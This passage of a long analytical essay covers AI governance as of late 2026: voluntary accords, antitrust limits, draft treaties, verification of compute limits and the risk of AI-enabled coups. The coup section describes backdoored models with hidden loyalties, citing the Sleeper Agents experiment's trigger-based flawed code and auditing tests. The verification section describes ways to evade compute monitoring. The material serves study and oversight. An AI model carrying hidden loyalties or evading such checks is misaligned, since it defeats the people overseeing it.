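These arrangements are sensible, and a company with all four might have acted sooner on the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei described it as only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. None of its four layers limits how fast companies may advance.

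### Why companies can't simply agree

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on slower releases, they could break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to release fewer products, or to release them later, looks much like a cartel's promise to limit output. Anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times the loss.

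Good intentions are a poor defence for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider the argument that competition was dangerous. Agreements about technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to make AI safer has a much better purpose, but a company's lawyers would still worry about it.

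Companies have options that carry less legal risk than a pact. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and they can lobby together for a law. Kaplan describes OpenAI's limits as something companies could adopt individually. But when a company acts alone, its rivals have no promise to rely on. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law would avoid that legal problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other.

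Anthropic had already drafted such a law. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Politico had published the confidential bill, which the company was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

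Amodei's November principles are closer to the critics' position on all three points. Agencies would license outside testers, and the government could use an administrative process to block a model that presented an "unacceptable risk". Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. The next bill Anthropic supports will make it clearer how much of this the company wants.

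### Who gains from the rules

Anthropic may be asking for rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the leading company shouldn't decide how fast everyone develops it. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in that position could gain from rules that kept its rivals behind.

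Amodei replies that Anthropic has asked for regulation for years, despite being accused of this. His proposals would also give power to government agencies and independent evaluators, and leave Anthropic open to lawsuits. But it is better to judge each rule by its effect on the leader's position. A waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the company in front and lets the others catch up. A limit on capability does the same once the leader reaches it. If every company had to halve its research, by contrast, they would all advance half as fast and the leader would stay ahead for twice as long. Expensive audits would also favour large companies unless small ones were exempt.

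By this test, Amodei's main proposals don't especially benefit Anthropic. Karpf's worry still applies to details such as which models count as frontier and what evaluators may publish. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the final text.

### What would make a slowdown last

Restraint gets harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. In Table 2, a developer with one rival should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With several rivals, it needs all of them to hold back, because any one could spoil the agreement. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 64% with two rivals but only 41% with four. Evaluators inside every company would help, because each developer could then respond to what the others were actually doing.

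Companies also have few good ways to deal with one that cheats. If they all went back to racing, they would punish the cheat but end the slowdown. If they jointly refused to do business with it, they could break competition law again. A government can stop one company's training run while the others continue to hold back, so Amodei's proposed power to block models matters more to a stable slowdown than any voluntary promise.

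An American law wouldn't cover Chinese developers, whose public models are about three to seven months behind American ones. If a 60-day wait delayed American superintelligence by about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it could use up most or all of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused some model launches, and rivals can't train on a model's answers until they can use it. But customers tired of waiting could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, and no American evaluator could make its developer hold back the next one.

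How much this matters depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei would be glad of an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and he wants governments to use that time to negotiate. If China refused, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

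## Could states agree to limit or stop development?

The American and Chinese governments have started talking about the dangers of AI, but neither has agreed to limit its own development. Some researchers and campaigners want a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence. Each country would need a way to check that the others were complying, and most of the tools for that do not exist yet.

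### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They published separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China called them an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". However, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence".

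The wording matters little in a dialogue but would matter much more in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" could cover either every AI system or only those far beyond human ability.

The two governments left most of the practical details open. Berkowitz notes that they haven't said which incidents are serious enough for the channel. They also haven't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wanted the next talks to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't. The American trade representative, cited in Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), said chip controls weren't on the agenda. The two sides also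 made no commitment to slow down.

Even a basic warning channel could help, since a quick call could stop one government from mistaking an accident like the Hugging Face break-in for an attack by the other.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nine days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But public accounts of the meeting don't describe a separate session of the dialogue, and on 24 November the caption to a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed it as due that month. If officials held a session, they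 don't seem to have published any results.

The leaders did discuss AI themselves. Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi calls more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is broader but vaguer than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could respect it fully and still build a superintelligence.

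The two governments also disagree about where any rules should come from. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Sarah Kreps told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for competition.

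### Proposals for a halt

The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is not binding, and it does not specify where the ban would begin, how anyone would enforce it or who would decide that the conditions had been met.

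The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, filled in those details a month later. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would accept these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
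- Developers must declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- For further training of an existing model, both limits are ten times lower.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a registered, monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The limits are strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the maximum. People could keep using existing AI, but developers couldn't train anything on that scale again. Small clusters are exempt because they would take years to reach the maximum. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

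The coalition would keep chips away from countries that refused to join. It could respond to violations with sanctions and, ultimately, with sabotage or military force. Like MAIM, the plan therefore relies on the threat of attack, but everyone would know the rules, and inspectors would normally have examined the evidence before anyone acted.

### Building it together

A joint project would offer states a benefit in return for what they give up. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost and publish the results.

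An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would only require its members to fund it, so companies could keep racing outside it. It might also be too small to matter, since CERN's annual budget is less than a tenth of what Alibaba alone has promised to spend each year on AI and cloud infrastructure. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is a stricter version in which only the joint laboratory could build the most advanced AI. States would have to stop everyone else from building it, which would take the same inspections as a moratorium. Publishing the results would also be far more dangerous than it is in particle physics.

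Forethought has studied another model, Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it, which gave the Americans about 61% of the vote at first. A 1971 agreement limited any member to 40%. Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up separate international systems that might compete with it.

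Intelsat shows that a country with a technological lead will sometimes share control in return for money, markets and political support. A similar organisation for AGI could merge several competitors into one project, which reduces the risk in most of the racing models. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped create a rival organisation. If China did the same, a joint project of American allies would turn the race between companies into one between blocs.

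### How inspectors could check

Verification would begin with finding the chips. Governments could combine manufacturers' sales records with declarations from owners, then check serial numbers. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a machine nearer the trusted computer.

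The count would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand hidden H100s would be only about 0.05% of the world's AI compute, but in less than ten months they could perform 10²⁶ operations, 100 times MIRI's limit. Smugglers have probably already brought far more chips than that into China.

Satellites and electricity records can help find large undeclared sites. Ten thousand H100 chips need about 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is hard to hide in an office block but not in a steelworks. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts and would be practically undetectable by these methods.

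The next step is to check what the declared chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes one way to do this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of its training.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and compare their fingerprints with that record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to make sure the record is genuine.

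If 1% of the chips have secretly been used for a forbidden model, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

Inspectors would visit data centres to count chips, check seals and attach devices that record traffic between machines. Employees could also report secret projects, through a protected channel or in interviews with inspectors.

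**Table 13. Ways to verify a limit on AI development**

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Registered chips that disappear | Chips smuggled or made in secret | Partly: Nvidia has optional location software, but there is no international register |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Small clusters, and what a known site is computing | Yes |
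| Checks on declared training | Oversized or secret runs on registered chips | Anything on hidden chips | Only as research |
| Inspections | Missing chips and altered equipment | Sites nobody has found | Not between states, though some companies admit evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Partly: California and the EU protect some AI whistleblowers |

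No single method of verification would be enough, but a cheat would have to get past all of them. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in time, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would succeed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One would be built into the chips, two would be separate devices attached to them, and three would rely on people. They warn that developers haven't yet built or properly tested some of this technology.

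### Would states let the inspectors in?

Even good inspection tools don't help if states refuse to allow their use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, so a state can disguise one as the other. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector with enough access to tell them apart might learn secrets about both. They think proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, are fundamentally flawed.

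The first reason has less force against a moratorium. MIRI's limit applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors wouldn't need to tell a military model from a civilian one. The second reason still applies, because inspectors could learn a lot about a country's secrets from its data centres. Shavit's method also requires the developer to keep a complete record of its training, which would be valuable to a spy. Inspectors could repeat the training on a sealed computer that reveals only whether the results match, but both countries would have to trust that computer.

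Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel," in which leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, through measures such as digital watermarks, separate hardware and isolated networks. Outsiders would have to follow these standards to buy advanced military AI. Companies might join because governments are big customers and exclusion is expensive. For example, American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets.

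A cartel looks easier to achieve than a moratorium, and it would leave room for later agreements on particular weapons. But it wouldn't limit how capable AI became, so it would do little about loss of control. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that nobody would gain an overwhelming advantage by reaching AGI first. They accept that if this is wrong, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement.

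They also consider a deal between two leading powers insufficient, because too many other countries and companies matter. The distribution of compute is somewhat more hopeful, since the United States and China have received about 82% of the world's total since 2022. Together, the two countries could stop most frontier training, but the remaining 18% of compute is easily enough to train a frontier model, so other countries would have to join fairly soon.

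### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty helped, as did American security guarantees, which persuaded several allies not to build their own.

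Like a nuclear weapon, a frontier model needs a scarce physical input that few companies can produce. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures are also relevant to an AI agreement. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while the government worked on a bomb elsewhere, and they learned the full extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea used its right to withdraw from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

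AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make a halt harder. Thousands of businesses want AI chips, far more than need highly enriched uranium. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other military strengths. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a moratorium on AI would restrict the United States and China most, because they are closest to superintelligence.

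The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons for everyone but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiations on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose company secrets without reliably catching cheats, much as critics now argue about AI inspections.

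In both biology and AI research, the same experiment can serve a good or a bad purpose. But a biological weapons laboratory can be small, whereas training a frontier model still requires a very large data centre, so a ban on large training runs should be easier to check. A ban on AI research would be closer to the biological case. The Soviet example also suggests that an agreement should not rely on whistleblowers. If each of 500 people in a secret project had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the project would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret that year. Yet the Soviet programme, with a far larger staff, hid its scale for some 15 years because talking was so dangerous.

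The United States also had a motive for giving up biological weapons that doesn't apply to AI. It gave them up in 1969 partly because its leaders thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, but American and Chinese leaders don't think nuclear weapons make AI unnecessary.

### Cheating and hidden research

Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement can survive the temptation to cheat only if a state that cheats could gain only a small advantage and hide it only briefly. People who believe superintelligence would give its builder a decisive strategic advantage have the strongest reason to want a moratorium, but they can't expect the advantage from cheating to be small, as Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties show.

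Their best answer to cheating is to stop early. If the limit is far below the dangerous level, a state that cheats has further to go in secret, which gives inspectors more time to catch it. But the margin is shrinking. MIRI's researchers believed their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that better AI or new methods could weaken it. Since then, AI has taken over more AI research, and a state that cheats could start from existing models. States would probably have to secure the most advanced of these, which isn't possible for open-weight models.

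Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on compute. Suppose algorithms keep getting four times as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated in 2025. Sixteen unregistered H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. After about 14 months of such progress, a year of computing on those chips would be enough to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. After about six years, it would be enough to match one that takes 10²⁷ operations today.

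Supporters of a moratorium reply that progress would slow because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and many would leave the field if their work became illegal. This is plausible, and it means a treaty could delay development by years even if it couldn't last forever. But the ban on research would be the hardest part to check, since a few people can develop an idea without a data centre. If AI could do the research, there would also be fewer people who could report violations.

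### What a halt would cost

If methods improved fourfold a year, states would have to cut the limits by three-quarters each year to keep the same abilities out of reach. After three years, the maximum training run would fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.6 × 10²². The largest unregistered cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to a quarter of one, roughly equivalent to a high-end gaming graphics card, so inspections that began with giant data centres would eventually extend to home computers.

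This is the most serious objection to a moratorium that lasts for decades. A slower rate of improvement would postpone the problem, and states could give the treaty an expiry date so that they would have to renew the inspectors' powers openly. But if the treaty expired before anyone had solved alignment, the race would restart with better algorithms and perhaps many more chips. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence avoid that danger, but they could keep a ban in place indefinitely, because some scientists will always disagree.

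A halt would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. But a catastrophe could kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, so a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of that happening by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion). The threshold would be lower if superintelligence saved fewer people or if one also counted future generations.

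The first years of a halt could easily pass this test if researchers used them well. Later years would be less likely to pass, especially if the ban stopped researchers from training the models they needed to study. This favours a pause with a definite research programme over an open-ended ban. Existing AI would also remain available, and most businesses have barely begun to use it, which weakens the complaint about lost benefits.

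Governments could prepare before they settle these arguments. They could count chips, test Shavit's method on each other's data centres and agree on what to report through the incident channel, without promising to stop anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they later wanted a halt during a crisis, they would need verification equipment that takes years to design, test and install.

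## Who would check those in control?

Officials who could find every chip and stop any training run would be very powerful. So would a company that built superintelligence first, or a coalition that could forbid everyone else from building it. Critics therefore object that controlling a few key companies and states could concentrate the power that control is meant to contain.

### How a few people could seize a country

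In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, such as a president's inner circle or the executives of an AI company, could use AI to take over even an established democracy. Katzke and Futerman had already cited this danger as a reason not to race.

People who seize power have always needed helpers. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament held back, and legislators voted the decree down within three hours. AI soldiers and officials that obeyed one leader would remove this check. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the leader needs only five people, the chance is 77%. Real soldiers tend to obey or refuse together,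 so the true difference is probably smaller, though still likely large.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. A senior engineer could train a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally in every test. The armed forces might then buy it. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Nobody has shown that all of this would work, but Anthropic has tested parts of it. In its *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024), a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of auditors a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had only about as much access as a customer, did not.

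A group could also seize power by using AI that nobody else has. Company leaders can use their best model months before the public, without the usual safeguards, and run huge numbers of copies to plan a coup or hack the armed forces. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of top AI companies consider models now in development too powerful ever to release. Keeping such a model private protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also means only insiders can use it.

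Davidson and his co-authors propose several safeguards:

- Developers and governments would publicly forbid their AI to help anyone seize power, and military AI would have to obey the law rather than one person.
- Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and security systems would prevent any one person from secretly changing a model.
- Legislators, courts and independent evaluators would have access to very capable models too, and armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers.

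Using several suppliers makes one person much less likely to control the whole army, but makes some part of it more likely to mutiny. If each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of selling a model with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one does is 27%.

Designing an AI that refuses illegal orders is also hard. Someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and people who worry about loss of control don't want an AI that resists its operators. Developers could allow the AI to decline to act but not to resist being switched off or retrained. A plotter could then retrain it to obey, unless retraining needed the approval of several people who didn't answer to the plotter.

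These safeguards are easier to agree on now, while no leader can be sure of being the one who benefits from a coup. A coup would also be very risky for the plotters, because they would be handing an army to AI and removing the people who could stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face might make a careful plotter hesitate, but a reckless one might go ahead, lose control of the AI, and leave everyone worse off than a successful coup would have.

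### Who decides what counts as a danger

Most people can't judge for themselves how dangerous advanced AI is. They rely on a small group of researchers and companies, some of whom also offer to manage the danger. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, on these grounds. They trace its most influential ideas to Bostrom and identify three beliefs behind them:

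- Humanity should be able to use technology to become something better than human.
- The more happy lives there are, the better.
- The effects of our choices on the far future can matter more than their effects on people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. The second is a specific version of consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged only by their results. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey were consequentialists.

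Such beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's original definition would include a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made major technological progress. Someone who accepts this definition has a strong reason to want superintelligence eventually. Cremer and Kemp point out that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ranks AI as the biggest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making AGI safe, instead of a moratorium or a survey of what citizens want.

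They also object that billionaires have provided much of the field's money and that most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. In a later version of the essay, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the field's main approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

A similar criticism came from inside an AI company. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours job candidates who share its concerns. Outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who gains power, and resist. People worried about AI may then seek still more control, which provokes more resistance. Ngo would rather the community informed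 the public, helped to prevent any concentration of power, and cared more about whether decision-makers were competent than whether they already agreed with it.

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and an AI company benefits if its critics have less influence. He acknowledges that AI companies seek power too, but says people already expect that of them. A later reviewer of the essay doubts that a more cooperative approach would have changed much. The reviewer thinks American politics is so divided that AI safety was bound to become a partisan issue once enough voters cared about it.

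The criticism of the experts' authority doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger, as Cremer and Kemp accept. They also think most people would agree that extinction is bad. The case for control can therefore rest on the lives of people alive today, without any special view of the far future. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about moratoria is less true than it was in 2021, now that MIRI's draft treaty and the Statement on Superintelligence exist. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that recent polling found broad public support for more oversight of AI.

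The criticism is much stronger for decisions about which risks are worth taking. Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept in return for faster medical progress. Companies now make that decision whenever they set their own safety thresholds. The accusation that the laws they draft suit their interests adds to the mistrust.

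The people who check the companies also come from a small circle. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organisation from which METR later split off. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He wants the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour it can verify. In a comment that appears to be about this appointment, Ngo, who has since left OpenAI, argues that AI companies captured much of "AI safety" and that Christiano's new role commits him to not discussing them honestly. Christiano's statement is more critical of the industry than that suggests. But few people with the expertise to check the companies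 have no ties to them, so independent oversight will remain difficult until governments train and pay more people to do it.

### When AI becomes a security issue

In international relations, securitisation means treating an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). A leader presents something as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the leader can break rules that would normally apply. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

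Cremer and Kemp think ideas about existential risk are especially open to this kind of use. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might let almost anyone devastate civilisation. Bostrom considers whether preventing this could require constant surveillance of everyone. An authoritarian government could take over such a system, and some people would fear that tyranny more than the technology.

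Securitisation can narrow debate, because people who question the policy start to look disloyal. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954, and one of the charges against him was that he had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Securitisation also brings secrecy, which can keep information even from people who are supposed to be in charge. Harry Truman, the US vice-president, received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. A secret superintelligence project could leave legislators just as uninformed, and therefore unable to stop abuses.

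Countries outside the race have even less influence. The American export rule of January 2025 would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips fairly freely while limiting sales to most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India. MIRI's draft treaty would allow its members to use force against countries that never signed it. Such countries could lose access to useful technology, or have a data centre bombed, because of a rivalry they didn't start. But a global catastrophe would kill their people too, so they have as much reason as anyone to want some form of control, and a better case for objecting that nobody has consulted them about which form than for objecting to control itself.

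Supporters of security measures can reply that some secrecy is necessary, since publishing the details of a new way to hack power stations would help attackers. Emergencies can also require faster action than legislatures usually manage. One compromise is to give emergency powers an expiry date, but this works only if the people who can renew them let them expire. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

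### Openness as a counterweight

If the danger is that a few people will control superintelligence, one remedy is to let many people build and use powerful AI. Altman and Brockman write that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. Supporters of open-weight models also want people to be able to download the models, because a company can cut off a customer but can't recall a model that has been downloaded.

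The usual reply is that wide access spreads dangerous capabilities too. If 50 million people use a model and one in a million wants to cause mass harm with it, there are 50 attackers. If only three executives control the model, there may be no attackers, but any of the three could do far more damage than an ordinary user.

Which danger is worse depends partly on how easily people can defend themselves. In computer security, defence is possible but difficult. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI found critical flaws in internet infrastructure in October 2026, so that people could repair them. In the same month, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The case for openness is weaker for biological weapons, because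 testing and producing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software repair.

Openness is also a weaker check on the powerful than it appears. Someone with an open-weight model and a few chips can't match a company that runs a million copies of a better one. In most models of the race, developers also take less care when there are more of them.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes between several kinds of openness. He thinks it is probably good for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, since others can copy the methods and judge the goals. Sharing source code and scientific results spreads benefits quickly and makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. But it also keeps rivals close together, so a developer might lose the race by using a safety method that takes extra time. Giving legislators and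 auditors access to powerful models without publishing the parameters would keep some of the benefits of openness and avoid much of this risk.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead of the technology. One or more companies would develop AGI under the law of their home country, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The home government would regulate the companies, help protect them from spies and promise not to confiscate foreigners' shares. Bostrom calls the arrangement very imperfect but thinks it could start sooner than an international laboratory, because companies and stock markets already exist. Foreign governments with a large stake would also have less reason to sabotage the project.

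But shares would distribute the profits very unequally. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so if people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, those four billion people would own about 2% of AGI. Shares also don't always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller part of its stock. And a government that had just gained a decisive advantage could break its promise not to confiscate anything. Open investment therefore looks more useful for sharing the gains from AGI than for restraining the people who run it.

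### The dispute of November 2026

People might also lose power without a coup, by handing decisions to AI one after another. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that executives at other companies were objecting to a view that unnamed sources described as common inside Anthropic. Some employees there reportedly believed that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. They add that if AI prevents other kinds of deaths better than any person could, it may be wrong to insist on human control.

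Mills quoted Amodei's earlier remarks, including one from February in which he favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. A slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An old slide and unnamed sources are weak evidence of the company's current plans, though Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report.

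Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. He would accept some limits even on such tasks, particularly when AI builds the next generation of AI or threatens to destroy jobs too quickly.

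Amodei's rivals have stated fairly similar positions. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's complaint that some unnamed chief executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans. The complaint is fair in that all these companies sell AI that does more and more work by itself. The capability limits OpenAI proposed five days later partly address it.

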